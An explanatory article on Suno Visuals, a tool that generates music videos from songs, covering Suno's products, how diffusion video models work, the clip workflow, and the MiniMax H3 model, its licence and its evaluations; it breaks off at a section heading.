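# Suno Visuals, a tool that generates music videos from songs

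## Suno and its move from songs to video

Suno Visuals is a tool that turns songs into video. Suno, an American company whose main product generates music, released it on 17 November 2026. In *Introducing Visuals*, Jack Brody (2026), the company's chief product officer, wrote that the tool uses a song in a user's library to make video clips of up to 15 seconds, lyric videos that move with the beat, and still images such as album art. Users can edit and extend the clips and join them into a full music video.

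### What Suno sells

Suno's main product turns a written instruction, called a prompt, into a song. Tianshi, in *Suno*, a company profile for Contrary Research, gives the example "a sad acoustic song about rain", which produces a recording with vocals, lyrics and instruments within seconds. Each prompt produces two versions of the song, and both go into the user's library, from which Visuals later takes its material. Users who want more control can write their own lyrics, upload a recording, pick a male or female voice, or move a slider that controls how strange the song may get.

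Four colleagues from Kensho, a financial technology company, founded Suno in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2022. According to Tianshi, they first planned to build software for searching and analysing music libraries, and music generation began as an after-hours project. An early version of the music generator ran as a bot on the chat service Discord in mid-2023, and the browser version followed that December.

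Suno's current song models date from 9 September 2026. According to Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026), v6-mini is free, while v6 and the less predictable v6-wild are for paying users. Besides typing a sentence, users can now start a song from a photograph, a voice memo or a video, or ask for a single change to a finished song, such as a gospel choir in the chorus.

Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reported in September that more than 100 million people have used Suno, by the company's own count. Lazarus (2026), writing in Fortune, calls these lifetime users, so the figure includes people who made one song and never came back. A little over 2 million users pay. Tianshi's figure of 7 million songs a day, as of December 2025, is a better sign of activity.

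Suno earns most of its money from subscriptions. Tianshi's profile from August 2026 lists three plans. Free users get 50 credits a day, enough for about ten songs, but may not use the songs commercially. Pro costs $10 a month for 2,500 credits, and Premier costs $30 a month for 10,000 credits plus Suno Studio, a program for editing songs track by track. Both paid plans allow commercial use. In February 2026 Suno passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue, the amount subscriptions would bring in over a year if they stayed at their current level. With 2 million subscribers, that averages $12.50 a month each, which suggests that most of them are on Pro.

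Investors value Suno much more highly than its current income would suggest. In June 2026, Mikey Shulman, its co-founder and chief executive, announced in *The Next Chapter for Suno* that the company had raised more than $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion. Suno has licensing deals with some music companies and is fighting lawsuits from others.

### Pictures before Visuals

Suno had been attaching pictures to songs for years before Visuals. Suno's *What's New*, a running list of features, includes cover images that paying users could generate from a prompt and, later, "looping video song art". For the latter, users uploaded a finished video of ten seconds or less, which played on the song's page in place of a still cover. Suno did not generate the video. Another feature, Scenes, generated a song from a photo or video.

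Hooks, which arrived on 22 September 2025, let users pair a song with a video they already had and publish the result, making it closer to TikTok than to Visuals. Suno's announcement, *Introducing Hooks!* (2025), promoted it as a way to make "short-form music videos" but stated that it "doesn't generate the video for you". According to Suno's *New feature* help page, the user picked a song of their own, a public song or one they had liked, chose where it should start, uploaded a video from their device, and decided whether to show the lyrics. They then posted the Hook to a feed where others could comment on it or remix the song. Making a Hook used no credits. On a later page comparing short-video tools, Suno again distinguished Hooks from products that create scenes from prompts.

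Animated cover art seems to have been Suno's first feature that generated moving pictures. It appeared with little announcement around 20 November 2025. The fullest description is *Suno Animated Cover Art* by Whittaker, a Suno user who found three ways to use the feature.

- *Image to video* took the song's existing cover and added motion, such as a slow zoom or drifting dust.
- *Text to video* made a short moving cover directly from a prompt.
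- *Text to image* made a still picture, which the user could then animate.

Each video run produced two square loops of about five seconds, and the user kept the better one. A run cost 100 credits, so one animated cover used as many credits as about twenty songs. Users complained about the price, and some reported losing credits when a run failed. By March 2026, when Whittaker updated the guide, Suno offered loops of five or ten seconds at two quality levels, for 50 to 200 credits a run.

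None of the controls Whittaker describes takes the song as an input. The picture and the text determined the loop, so it would have looked the same with any song. There was also no timeline for arranging several loops, so anyone who wanted a video for a whole song had to download the loops and assemble them in another program. Visuals changed both of these things. According to Brody's launch post, its clips follow the song's structure and its characters lip sync to the words.

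### Speech, and then video

Suno expanded from songs into spoken audio before it moved into video. On 1 October 2026 it opened its spoken-audio feature, Speech, to all users as a beta. *Introducing Speech (beta)* (Brody, 2026) presents it as the first audio model to generate a voice and its background music together, as one track. The user types a poem, a story or an idea, then describes the voice and the style of music. Suno's staff had used it for bedtime stories, meditations and dramatic readings of friends' text messages. Brody acknowledges that it has faults, including British accents that drift into Australian ones.

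The Speech announcement also includes the idea that Brody used six weeks later to explain Visuals. He calls it "creative entertainment", meaning that people enjoy making something for its own sake, whether or not anyone else hears it, and that new tools let more people do so. On this view, Suno's business is helping people enjoy making things, which started with music but isn't limited to it.

Brody writes in the launch post that video had always been the next step in Suno's plans, but until recently generating it was slow and too expensive for anyone except large businesses. He says a new generation of models changed that.

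Brody's explanation is plausible but somewhat too broad. Suno had been selling generated video to ordinary subscribers for a year. At the Pro plan's rate, the 100 credits for an animated cover came to about 40 cents, which individuals could easily afford. Longer, better video that fits a particular song had presumably been out of reach. Brody gives no figures for cost or speed, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge from his account. He also leaves out an obvious commercial reason, which is that users buy credits for Visuals separately from those for songs.

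He does not name the new models either. According to Suno's FAQ, Visuals runs on H3 Move, Suno's adaptation of the video model H3 from the Chinese company MiniMax. Hans (2026) cites the FAQ in *Suno Visuals de muziekgenerator maakt nu ook videoclips*, a report on the Dutch music site Digimuziek.

The two accounts of the launch also conflict on where the tool was available. Brody posted that it launched on the web, iOS and Android on the same day. Two days later, Hans reported that it worked only on the web and that Suno expected the phone apps to follow within weeks. A staggered release would explain the difference, though neither account describes one.

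### How a model makes video out of noise

Most video generators today are diffusion models, which make images or video by removing noise step by step. Noise here means random values, like the static on an old television.

To train such a model, developers collect a great many videos with descriptions and then spoil them on purpose. To a computer, a video is a long list of numbers for colour and brightness. The developers mix each number with a random one:

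noisy value = a × clean value + b × random value, where a² + b² = 1

The video is almost intact when b is close to 0 and nearly pure static when b is close to 1. A neural network is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. This one takes the noisy video, the noise level and the description, and estimates the random values that were mixed in. The developers added the noise themselves, so they know the correct values, and a program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the estimates become good.

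To make a new video, the program runs the process in reverse, starting from static with no clean video behind it. Suppose that one number in the video is currently −0.5, that a is 0.6 and b is 0.8, and that the network estimates the random part at −0.9. Solving the formula for the clean value gives (−0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) ÷ 0.6, or about 0.37. Early estimates like this are rough, so the program mixes 0.37 with the estimated noise again, but uses less noise (say a = 0.8 and b = 0.6), which gives about −0.25. The network then makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner video. After a few dozen such steps, almost no noise remains.

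In the usual design, all the frames of a clip go through these steps together, which helps keep a face the same from the first second to the fifth. Many systems reduce computation by working on a compressed form of the video and decompressing it at the end. A generator can offer two versions of the same request because starting from different static produces a different video, even with an identical prompt.

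The prompt has its effect at every step. Software converts the words into numbers, and these go into the network along with the noisy video. Many systems then strengthen the effect by making two estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerating the difference:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

If w is 1, this is just the estimate with the prompt. A larger w makes the video follow the prompt more closely, but if w is too large, the picture tends to become garish and stiff.

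A particular face is hard to describe in words, so many models also accept references, which are images, videos or sounds that the result should resemble or follow. The software converts a reference into numbers too, and the network uses them while it removes the noise. A photograph might serve as the first frame or set a character's appearance, and footage might supply a movement. A sound is often useful for its timing.

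Generating video takes a lot of computation, which helps explain Brody's point about cost. At 24 frames a second, a 15-second clip has 360 frames, and the network has to process all of them at each step. Many networks also compare every part of the video with every other part, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation for those comparisons.

Training a large video model from scratch is expensive, and a music company may not want to pay for it. The company can instead build on an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, and others can download them, run the model on their own computers and alter it, within the terms of a licence. The licence may restrict commercial use, and the developer may keep the training videos secret. Suno could build on H3 because its weights are open.

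One common way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data for a narrower purpose. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so a video model that can already produce a convincing face does not have to relearn faces, and the extra training can concentrate on something else, such as singing. Suno offers something similar for music through Custom Models, which it introduced alongside its v5.5 song model in March 2026. A user uploads at least six of their own tracks, and Suno trains a personal version of the model on them.

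## Making a clip and joining clips into a full video

To make a full music video with Visuals, the user generates many short clips and arranges them in order. Suno's software matches each clip to the music, but the user still does much of a director's work.

For example, a three-minute Suno song about missing the last train home might have 96 beats a minute and four beats to a bar. Each bar would then last 2.5 seconds, and an eight-bar chorus would last 20 seconds.

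### From song to clip

The user first brings the song into Visuals. Hans describes two ways to do this: dragging the song from the library to the Visuals tab, or choosing "Create Visual" on the song itself. The tab is in Suno's Create section, where users also make songs, according to gen-ai.news' *Suno now lets you make AI videos for your AI music* (2026), summarizing a report by The Verge. "Create Visual" is in the three-dot menu next to each song and is available only on the web.

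Users next choose a subject for the clip. They can use one of Suno's original characters or upload an image of their own after confirming that they have the rights to it. A prompt alone is probably enough too, because Suno's *Visuals Inspiration Guide*, a gallery of sample clips, includes full prompts that users can open in Visuals.

In a video with many clips, a character or an uploaded image keeps a person's appearance more consistent than words alone. Each clip starts from different static, so the words "a woman in a yellow raincoat" could produce a different woman every time. A picture of her gives the model the same face and coat to follow in every clip, though the model may still get details wrong.

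The user also has to choose the clip's length and quality. Hans lists two quality levels, Standard and Fast, and Fast is quicker and cheaper. A user who tries out ideas in Fast and then repeats the best one in Standard may get a clip that looks quite different, because the Standard clip will be a new attempt at the prompt unless Suno reuses the same static and the two settings work very similarly.

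The example's eight-bar chorus is too long for one clip. A clip of the maximum 15 seconds would cover only six bars, and if the song is built from four-bar phrases, as many pop songs are, it would end halfway through a phrase. Two ten-second clips of four bars each fit better. At that length the whole song needs 18 clips. Neither Brody's written announcement nor Hans's report explains how a user marks the passage for a clip.

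Suno then generates two versions of the clip and checks them for forbidden content before showing them. The user keeps the better one. Having two versions helps more than it might seem. Suppose that half of all versions are good enough to use, and that one version's success doesn't affect the other's. The chance that a run produces at least one usable version is then

1 − (1 − 0.5)² = 0.75

and the 18 clips would take 24 runs on average. If only 30 per cent of versions are usable, the chance falls to 51 per cent and the average rises to about 35 runs, or 70 versions to watch. These percentages are only illustrations, since neither Brody nor Hans gives a success rate.

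### Describing the picture

Suno's guide is meant to help the many people who can write a song but have never had to describe a camera angle. It sorts sample clips under eleven headings, and each clip comes with a line that users can copy into their own prompt. The table explains the headings and adds possible wording for the first half of the example's chorus.

| Heading in the guide | What it changes | Wording for the chorus |
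|---|---|---|
| Animation | The material or drawing style | Brushstroke-painted 3D animation |
| Live action | The kind of film it looks like | None, since this clip is animated |
| Color | The colours and film texture of the whole picture | Muted blues, apart from a yellow raincoat |
| Light | The source of light and the depth of the shadows | A single lamp overhead |
| Weather | The air, the light and the ground | Light rain |
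| Camera view | The camera's distance and angle | Medium close-up at eye level |
| Composition | The position of people and objects in the frame | Her face in the left third |
| Lenses | How close things feel and what stays sharp | The track behind her out of focus |
| Camera moves | Whether the camera travels, turns or stays still | A slow move towards her |
| Time and cuts | The length of each moment and what follows it | One continuous shot |
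| Effects | Impossible events and clouds of colour | None |

The samples are more specific than most people's first prompt would be. A prompt for "an old cartoon", for example, could produce any of the samples' three kinds of cel animation, the traditional method of painting figures on transparent sheets. "Hard-edged 1990s cel" has angular lines and heavy black shadows. "Impact cel with speed lines" has thick outlines and figures that snap from pose to pose. "Delicate pastel cel" has thin pencil-like lines and a soft glow around the lamps.

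The live-action samples include film noir, Spaghetti Western, German Expressionism and wuxia, a Chinese genre of martial-arts stories. The guide describes them mostly by what a viewer would see. For giallo, a style of Italian thriller, it describes red and blue light soaking velvet and skin. This helps readers who don't know the genre, and it probably helps the model too, since the word "giallo" alone leaves many visual details unspecified.

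The animation samples refer to periods and techniques, such as "Late-1990s hand-drawn feature animation", rather than to studios or films. That fits Suno's filters, which block prompts that try to imitate particular copyrighted works. Users who want a clip to resemble a particular film have to describe what they like about the film instead of naming it.

Put together, the prompt for the first half of the chorus might be:

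> This brushstroke-painted 3D animation is one continuous shot. A woman in a yellow raincoat sings on an empty railway platform at night, in light rain. The colours are muted blues, apart from the coat. A single lamp lights her from above. The camera moves slowly towards her from a medium close-up at eye level, with her face in the left third of the frame and the track behind her out of focus.

The prompt doesn't include the lyrics. Brody says clips pick them up from the song, so the user shouldn't have to type them again. The prompt specifies a close-up because lip sync only matters if viewers can see her mouth. It also specifies one camera movement and no cuts, since ten seconds is short and the model can get each extra instruction wrong.

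For the second half of the chorus, the user could keep the first four sentences and replace the rest:

> Wide shot from across the tracks. The camera stays still. The lights of the last train disappear into the dark on the left.

Repeating the descriptions of the style, coat, colours and lamp word for word should help the two clips look like parts of the same film. Her mouth is tiny in the wide shot, so a lip sync error there would hardly show.

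### Extending, cutting and rearranging

The user assembles the clips in the Visuals Editor, which has a timeline. Hans reports that users can extend, cut and reorder clips there, and alter them with written instructions. The resulting longer video is called a Sequence.

Video generators usually extend a clip by using its last frames as a reference, so the movement continues without a visible cut. Because each extension builds on generated footage, small mistakes can accumulate. A coat that is slightly too orange at 15 seconds may be clearly orange at 45. Neither Brody nor Hans says how Suno's version works or how many times a user can extend a clip. In the example, an extension would suit a chorus meant to play as one unbroken shot, while two separate clips are better for a cut from the close-up to the wide shot.

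Cutting and reordering take more care in a music video than in a silent one. If a clip shows the woman singing the first line of the chorus, moving it to a verse would leave her mouthing the wrong words. Trimming a second from its start would put her a second ahead of the vocals unless the remaining footage stays where it was on the timeline. Shots that don't clearly show the singer's mouth, such as the wide shot with the train, are much easier to move.

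Reusing clips for repeated choruses might save some work. If the example's chorus comes three times, it takes up six of the 18 clips, so using the same two clips each time would leave 14 to make. Hans doesn't say whether the editor lets a clip appear more than once. Even if the lyrics are identical, the singer may hold a note longer in the last chorus, and then the lips would no longer match.

Users can change a clip that is nearly right with written instructions. They might ask for heavier rain or a red coat instead of writing the whole prompt again. It matters a lot how much of the original clip stays the same, because a new coat doesn't help if the woman's face changes too. Suno says that users of v6, its song model, can change one section of a song while preserving everything else. Brody makes no similar promise for video, saying only that users can "extend, edit and re-prompt with text".

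Most of what Suno Visuals automates is the work within each clip. The software draws and animates the pictures, matching the movement to the music and the mouths to the words. According to gen-ai.news, the lip sync needs no manual adjustment. The user supplies the idea and the prompts, picks one version from each pair, and decides where each clip goes and where it ends. The user also has to catch inconsistencies between clips, such as a raincoat that has a hood in the verse but not in the chorus.

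gen-ai.news' *Suno's new Visuals feature pairs AI-generated music with AI-generated video* (2026), another of the site's summaries, describes the goal as a complete audio-visual package from a single prompt or song. That may be true of a short clip for social media. A video for a whole song takes many more decisions.

### Lyric videos, still images and formats

A lyric video shows the words of a song on screen as the singer reaches them. It avoids some of the hardest problems of a music video, since it needs no story or singing character. For a song made in Suno, the software usually has the words as text already, but it still has to find when the singer reaches each one. Brody and Hans don't mention a choice of font or colour, or a way to correct a line that appears too early. Those controls matter to musicians who want their videos to match the rest of their artwork.

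Visuals also makes still images from prompts, for use as album covers or thumbnails. This overlaps with Suno's older cover art tool. Between March and September 2026, Suno improved that tool on the web so that users could drop in an image, describe a change, and get back a new image or a video. The tool also works for playlists, profile pictures and profile banners. Album art became more useful on Suno in autumn 2026, when the company began letting users publish their songs as albums.

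Hans lists three video export formats: 9:16 (vertical), 1:1 (square) and 16:9 (widescreen). He recommends them for TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, but doesn't say whether Suno changes a finished video's shape by cropping it or by generating the picture again.

If it crops, the user should choose the shape before writing any prompts. Cutting a 16:9 picture to 9:16 at full height keeps

(9/16) ÷ (16/9) = 81/256

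of its width, or about 32 per cent. A crop from the middle would therefore remove both the left and the right third of the frame. In the example the woman's face is in the left third, so the TikTok version of the chorus would show an out-of-focus railway track. A square crop keeps 56 per cent of the width and would probably cut through her face. For a video that has to work in all three shapes, it is safer to put the singer in the middle.

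### Availability on the web and on phones

Visuals has been available on the web since 17 November 2026, but its release date on phones is less certain. Brody's announcement included the iOS and Android apps, while Hans said two days later that they were still to come. TecStudio's *Suno cria vídeos de até 15 segundos para acompanhar músicas* (2026), an article on a Brazilian technology site, listed all three platforms on the morning after the announcement.

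TecStudio may simply have repeated the announcement, so its agreement with Brody doesn't prove much. The summary of The Verge's report is better evidence because it includes a detail that isn't in Brody's post, that phone users get the Visuals tab but not the menu route. Someone had either seen the tool in the app or heard about it from Suno. The other gen-ai.news summary describes Visuals as "rolling out", which would fit a gradual release, but it is a weak source. It states that Suno's output had been audio-only until then, although Suno's cover art tool could already make videos.

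Most likely, the phone release began on 17 or 18 November and hadn't reached everyone by the 19th. Hans may also have relied on an outdated Suno page.

### Early reactions

The first reports on Visuals were news items rather than tests, and neither Hans nor gen-ai.news reports making a clip. Hans calls the results in Suno's demos astonishing but doubts that ordinary users will manage the same. He describes other services that promise to turn songs into videos as frustrating, because users run out of credits while getting results they didn't want. gen-ai.news leaves open whether the video is as good as that of specialised tools.

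The demos are weak evidence of what a user will get. Brody posted thirteen without saying how many attempts each one took, so they could be the best of many. They are also separate clips, so they don't show whether a character would still look like the same person across the 18 clips the example song would need. Hans suggests that curious users start with the trial credits that Pro and Premier subscribers receive, or with the smallest credit pack.

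## The video model behind it: MiniMax H3 and Suno's H3 Move

Visuals uses H3 Move, Suno's adaptation of MiniMax's H3 model. Suno has published very little about H3 Move, so the best guide to how Visuals works is MiniMax's fairly detailed description of H3.

### What H3 accepts and produces

H3 makes videos with sound. They last 4 to 15 seconds at 24 frames a second, according to MiniMax's model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights. Visuals has the same 15-second limit. To offer longer clips, Suno would have had to change the model or join several outputs.

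MiniMax released two versions of H3 for different kinds of input. The simpler one works from a prompt, and users can also supply a picture for the first frame, the last frame or both. The other accepts up to nine images, three videos and three sound recordings as references, but no more than twelve files in all. The videos can last up to 15 seconds in total, and so can the recordings.

Visuals probably builds on the version with the wider range, since the simpler one doesn't accept sound. Suno's software could give it a passage from the song, a picture of the character and the user's prompt. MiniMax's launch announcement for H3 includes a similar example, in which a character from a picture sings to match a recording while a reference video supplies the camera movement. So H3 could already make characters sing before Suno adapted it.

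However, H3 accepts a sound recording only if an image or a video comes with it. This rule would stop a Visuals user from typing a prompt without choosing a picture, unless Suno's software makes a picture first or Suno has removed the restriction. The original characters that Suno supplies meet the requirement, whether or not Suno added them for that reason.

H3 can generate widescreen, square and vertical video directly, so Suno has no technical need to crop a widescreen clip for TikTok if the user chooses vertical before generating the video.

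H3's sound is good enough for speech and most music, but it falls short of CD quality. H3 produces stereo at 32,000 measurements a second, which can't represent frequencies above 16,000 hertz. CDs use 44,100 measurements a second and reach about 22,000 hertz. Suno would do better to put the original song over the finished video than to use H3's version, but Brody doesn't specify in the announcement which it does.

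### How H3 combines words, pictures and sound

MiniMax's full system has three parts. H3-Context-IR rewrites the user's request as a detailed plan, H3-Base generates the video, and H3-Regenerate-2K makes a sharper version.

The plans can be long. In one example on the model card, the user supplies a video of a man in a pink suit holding a black lamb, plus a recording of someone's voice. The plan keeps the man, the framing and the light unchanged. It also keeps some of the video's background music and uses the recording only as a model for the man's voice. It calls for his lips to close in a smile exactly when he stops speaking. Another plan, for a ten-second scene on a starship, places a cut at 4.5 seconds and describes the noises of the ship.

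MiniMax strongly recommends this planning step but didn't release the software for it, which relies on several models and services running on MiniMax's computers. Other companies can use the software online or build a replacement using MiniMax's prompting guides. Suno would have a head start on building one for music videos because it already has the lyrics of most of its songs as text.

H3-Base first converts all the material into numbers. It processes text with Qwen3-VL-32B, a language and image model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Pictures and videos also go through this model, which captures what they show, and through a separate compressor that preserves their appearance. Sound goes only through a compressor, so Qwen can process the lyrics if they are in the plan but can't extract them from the recording.

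The video compressor takes each square of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames and represents it with 24 numbers. Since every pixel has three colour values, the original block contains

16 × 16 × 4 × 3 = 3,072 values

and the compressed version is 128 times smaller. H3 then combines four neighbouring blocks into a token, the basic unit that the main network processes. A square 15-second clip, 768 pixels on each side, has about

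(768 ÷ 32)² × (360 ÷ 4) = 51,840 tokens

because each token covers 32 by 32 pixels and four of the clip's 360 frames. The sound compressor produces 40 tokens a second for each stereo channel, or 1,200 for the whole clip. Almost all the computation therefore goes into the picture.

The main network is a Transformer, a type of neural network that compares the parts of its input with one another. It has 33 billion weights in 52 layers, according to vLLM's *MiniMax H3*, a guide to running the model. The text, the references and the unfinished clip go through the same layers as one sequence. The network removes the noise from the picture and the sound together, so each can influence the other at every step. The sound isn't added afterward, according to Rob and Rolland's (2026) *MiniMax H3 Day-0 Support in ComfyUI*. ComfyUI is a program for running image and video models.

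Although a music video starts with a finished song, a model that can generate both video and sound probably benefits from having been trained to produce them together. Learning to generate a slamming door along with its bang requires learning when the two occur, which should also help the model time video to existing audio.

MiniMax has reduced H3's computation in several ways. It trained the released version to produce the prompt-strengthened estimate directly, instead of making separate estimates with and without the prompt, which roughly halves the computation. It also trained H3 to skip many comparisons between tokens, but the first public release doesn't include the software for skipping them, so it compares every token with every other one. For the square clip above, that is about 2.7 billion comparisons in each layer, not counting the references.

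At full precision, the main network takes 66.3 gigabytes, and the version of Qwen that H3 uses takes another 51.5. Models this large require data-centre hardware, but compressed versions need much less memory. Rob and Rolland report that H3 can run on an RTX 3060, a mid-range graphics card for home computers.

H3-Base produces video with a shorter side of 768 pixels by default. To reach 2K, the system feeds this video and the original references back into the model, which generates the video again. H3 can then copy details such as blurred lettering on a shop sign from a reference picture, whereas ordinary enlargement software has to guess because it only has the small video. MiniMax also left this second step out of the release. Brody's announcement doesn't give a resolution for Visuals, and H3's 2K limit doesn't show that Suno's clips reach 2K.

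MiniMax acknowledges that H3 needs better visual detail in some scenes, a better understanding of its inputs, and probably a larger network. It trained H3 on images, video with sound, and sound alone, without treating speech, effects and music separately. In its announcement, MiniMax describes the material for references and editing as entirely "real, natural data", but doesn't say where it came from.

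### The licence

MiniMax released H3's weights on 3 August 2026. Its two earlier video models, Hailuo 01 and Hailuo 02, had remained closed. MiniMax calls H3 "open source" in *最新发布*, its list of company news, but DeepLearning.AI, an education company, headlined its report *Minimax’s State-of-the-Art Video Model Is Only Minimally Open*. The headline is fair, because anyone can download the weights but the licence excludes many potential users.

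The standard licence doesn't cover the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. In a public question-and-answer thread, *Any License Question Ask here!*, MiniMax attributes the US exclusion to its copyright litigation with Hollywood studios and the others to unsettled rules on AI video. It describes the exclusions as temporary. MiniMax offers its online service worldwide because it can filter requests there, but it can't control what people do with downloaded weights.

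The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI* reports that the licence limits commercial use to companies with less than $20 million in revenue. Atlas Cloud, which sells access to AI models, adds that commercial users must display the name "MiniMax H3" in their product. Atlas Cloud competes for the same customers, so its account is weaker evidence than the licence itself.

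Suno can't rely on the standard licence. It is an American company, and its annual recurring revenue of more than $300 million is over fifteen times the limit. It presumably has a separate agreement, though Brody's announcement doesn't mention one.

Companies in the excluded places can apply to MiniMax for a licence if they commit to suitable safeguards. MiniMax promises to review how each applicant plans to use the model. However, someone who appears to work for MiniMax told a user in the thread that applicants get access automatically, which suggests the review may be minimal.

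They can also buy a licence from Comfy, the company behind ComfyUI. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026) describes an enterprise licence for teams that build MiniMax's models into their own products. The licence has no user limit and includes weights that aren't available to the public, such as the undistilled weights from before MiniMax trained the network to combine its two estimates. Developers often prefer undistilled weights for fine-tuning because further training can interfere with that shortcut.

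Comfy's licences exclude companies that resell the model or simply run it for others as a service. Visuals looks more like a finished product than a resale of H3, but the boundary isn't obvious when customers pay for each generation. Suno may have avoided the question by negotiating its own terms with MiniMax.

### Other models built on H3

Suno is one of many companies that have adapted H3. ifanr's *中国模型进入美国AI音乐平台，MiniMax H3支撑Suno视频新功能* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, counts more than 1,400 models that developers built on H3 in the first 100 days. It also reports more than 140 million downloads of H3 and models derived from it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, but gives no source for either figure. Download counts include automated and repeated downloads, so the number of people using H3 is certainly far smaller.

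Its examples are more informative than its totals, because they show how far others have been able to change the model:

- *H3 Max*, from the AI hosting company fal, is for generating video in real time.
- *MiniMax H3 480P*, made with the Chinese platform RunningHub, produces smaller pictures.
- *Open-H3-Regenerate-2K*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and a team at MIT, enhances the resolution of videos.
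- *Pika H3 Flex* comes from Pika, an American company that makes video tools.

Developers have also used versions of H3 for live streams and a 24-hour AI television channel. The NVIDIA and MIT project might give Suno a way to get sharper clips without MiniMax's closed software, though ifanr doesn't connect the project with Visuals.

### How good H3 is

Viewers rated H3 among the best video models when its weights came out. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranks video generators by asking people to choose between two videos without telling them which model made each. The Decoder reported that in August 2026, the company ranked H3 first for video editing, second for making video from text and third for making video from an image. H3 was the first model with open weights to lead one of the company's video rankings.

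H3 may not have kept its second and third places for long. On the day MiniMax released the weights, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released Seedance 2.5, which makes 30-second clips with sound. The rankings also don't show how large the gaps between models were. Viewers may only slightly prefer a model to the one ranked just below it, or they may choose it almost every time.

General rankings are also a weak guide to how well a model makes music videos. Viewers comparing two clips of a horse on a beach will mostly judge the picture and the movement, but a beautiful clip can still fail in a music video if the drummer hits the drums at the wrong moment.

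A September evaluation is more useful for judging how well H3 connects pictures with sound. In *Can MiniMax-H3 Reason About the Physical World?*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that deliberately left out the most important information, so H3 had to work out what should happen from the accompanying images, videos or sounds. In one example, a picture shows three cups made of different materials, and a recording reveals which one falls off the table.

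The researchers, mostly at the National University of Singapore, prepared 517 cases in four groups. They combined existing collections of recordings and footage with material from other AI models, then had experts check that the inputs contained enough evidence for an answer.

| Task | What H3 received | Example | Cases | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | Several views of a scene | Put a cup and a spoon on a tray | 200 | 43.5% |
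| Working out the source of a sound | A picture and a recording | Show which cup fell | 146 | 27.4% |
| Continuing events sensibly | The start of a video | Stop a car when a ball rolls into the road | 100 | 56.0% |
| Combining video and sound | A video and a recording | Correct a scene that conflicts with spoken instructions | 71 | 47.9% |

Three experts judged each result separately and then compared their verdicts. Many videos could satisfy the same task, so the experts didn't require a match with a single correct one. But they failed even realistic videos that showed the wrong event. H3 succeeded in 217 cases, or 42 per cent.

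H3 did worst on tasks where it had to use sound to decide what to show. It showed a cabinet opening in response to the right noise and the paper moving in a typewriter, but it confused a cat with a dog and one cleaning appliance with another. Of these tasks, it did best on those with natural sounds, succeeding in 12 of 22 cases. It succeeded in 28 of the other 124 cases, or 23 per cent.

H3 succeeded in four of the group's 16 music cases. With so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 50 per cent. The cases seem to test whether H3 can tell which of several visible instruments is playing, and they don't measure singing or dancing. They are still relevant to Visuals because if a clip shows a guitarist and a drummer while only the drums are playing, the guitarist's hands shouldn't move.

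The comparison between the groups doesn't establish that H3 handles sound badly. Zhao and colleagues point out that the groups also differ in their prompts and in what H3 has to produce. H3 might, for example, identify the right cup but fail to animate its fall. The researchers suggest repeating the tests with the sound removed or replaced to show how much difference the sound makes. They tested no other model on these cases and used Seedance 2.0 only as a source of test videos, so the scores don't show whether H3 is better or worse than its rivals.

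Most people would also give Visuals an easier task, because they can write that the woman sings while the train leaves instead of expecting the model to infer it. The low scores matter more for Suno's promise that clips follow the song, because that depends on information the user may never write down.

### What Suno has disclosed about H3 Move

Suno names H3 Move and its base model on the Visuals product page, according to Eastmoney's *AI音乐巨头Suno进军视频生成赛道 底层能力来自中国模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Cailian. This agrees with the FAQ that Hans cited. In the launch announcement, Brody says only that Suno "optimized the model behind Visuals to complement your music".

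The evidence that Suno used its own data is less direct. Eastmoney reports the claim without identifying a source. ifanr attributes it to Brody, who reportedly said that the data made the model better suited to music videos, but it doesn't quote him or give the occasion. The claim is plausible, since fine-tuning requires data and Suno has an unusually large amount of music.

To teach a video model how a singer should move, Suno would need videos paired with their music, not just songs. It could have licensed or filmed them, or used material from its own platform, such as the videos that users pair with songs in Hooks. None of these reports identifies the videos Suno used, and "its own data" could mean data that Suno owns, licenses or stores.

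The method is unknown too. Suno may have adjusted all of H3's weights, which would require a lot of computing power. A cheaper and very common method, called LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them:

new weights = W + B × A

Here W is a table of existing weights, and B and A are much smaller tables whose product is a correction the same size as W. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. If B is 5,000 by 32 and A is 32 by 5,000, Suno would only have to train 320,000 numbers, 1.3 per cent as many. Comfy's licences explicitly allow this method.

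Some of the improvement might also come from software outside the model that turns lyrics and song sections into detailed plans. This could make the clips fit the music better without any change to the model's weights. Suno could also call this optimisation, and users would have no way to distinguish it from a change to the weights.

H3 Move probably shares H3's design. Fine-tuning normally changes a model's weights but not its structure, so H3 Move most likely still has a 33-billion-weight Transformer that processes picture and sound together. Replacing that Transformer would have taken Suno much more work and left it with less reason to start from H3.

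H3's test results may not apply to H3 Move. Training on singers may have improved the faces and mouths in H3 Move while making it worse at things that rarely appear in music videos. Suno may also have given up some quality for speed, especially in Visuals' Fast mode. If Artificial Analysis tested MiniMax's online service, H3's high rankings also reflect the benefit of planning software that Suno may not be using.

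The sound test gives users something specific to check, but it doesn't provide a score for Visuals. Suno might have fixed the problem with musicians but not the one with falling cups. To find out, someone would have to give H3 and H3 Move the same songs, pictures and prompts, and have viewers judge the results without knowing which model made them. Suno hasn't published such a comparison, even though it has both models and would benefit from a good result.

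## How generated video is matched to a song

Brody promises clips that follow a song's structure, reflect its lyrics and lip sync to them, but Suno hasn't said how Visuals does this. Research papers from 2025 and 2026 describe several methods for each, and Suno could be using any of them or its own.

The research systems *AutoMV* (Tang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), *AgentMV* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) and *MVWeaver* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) are especially useful guides because they turn a whole song into a finished video. Each system analyses the song, plans the video with language models, and then generates the clips and joins them.

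### Beats, bars and sections

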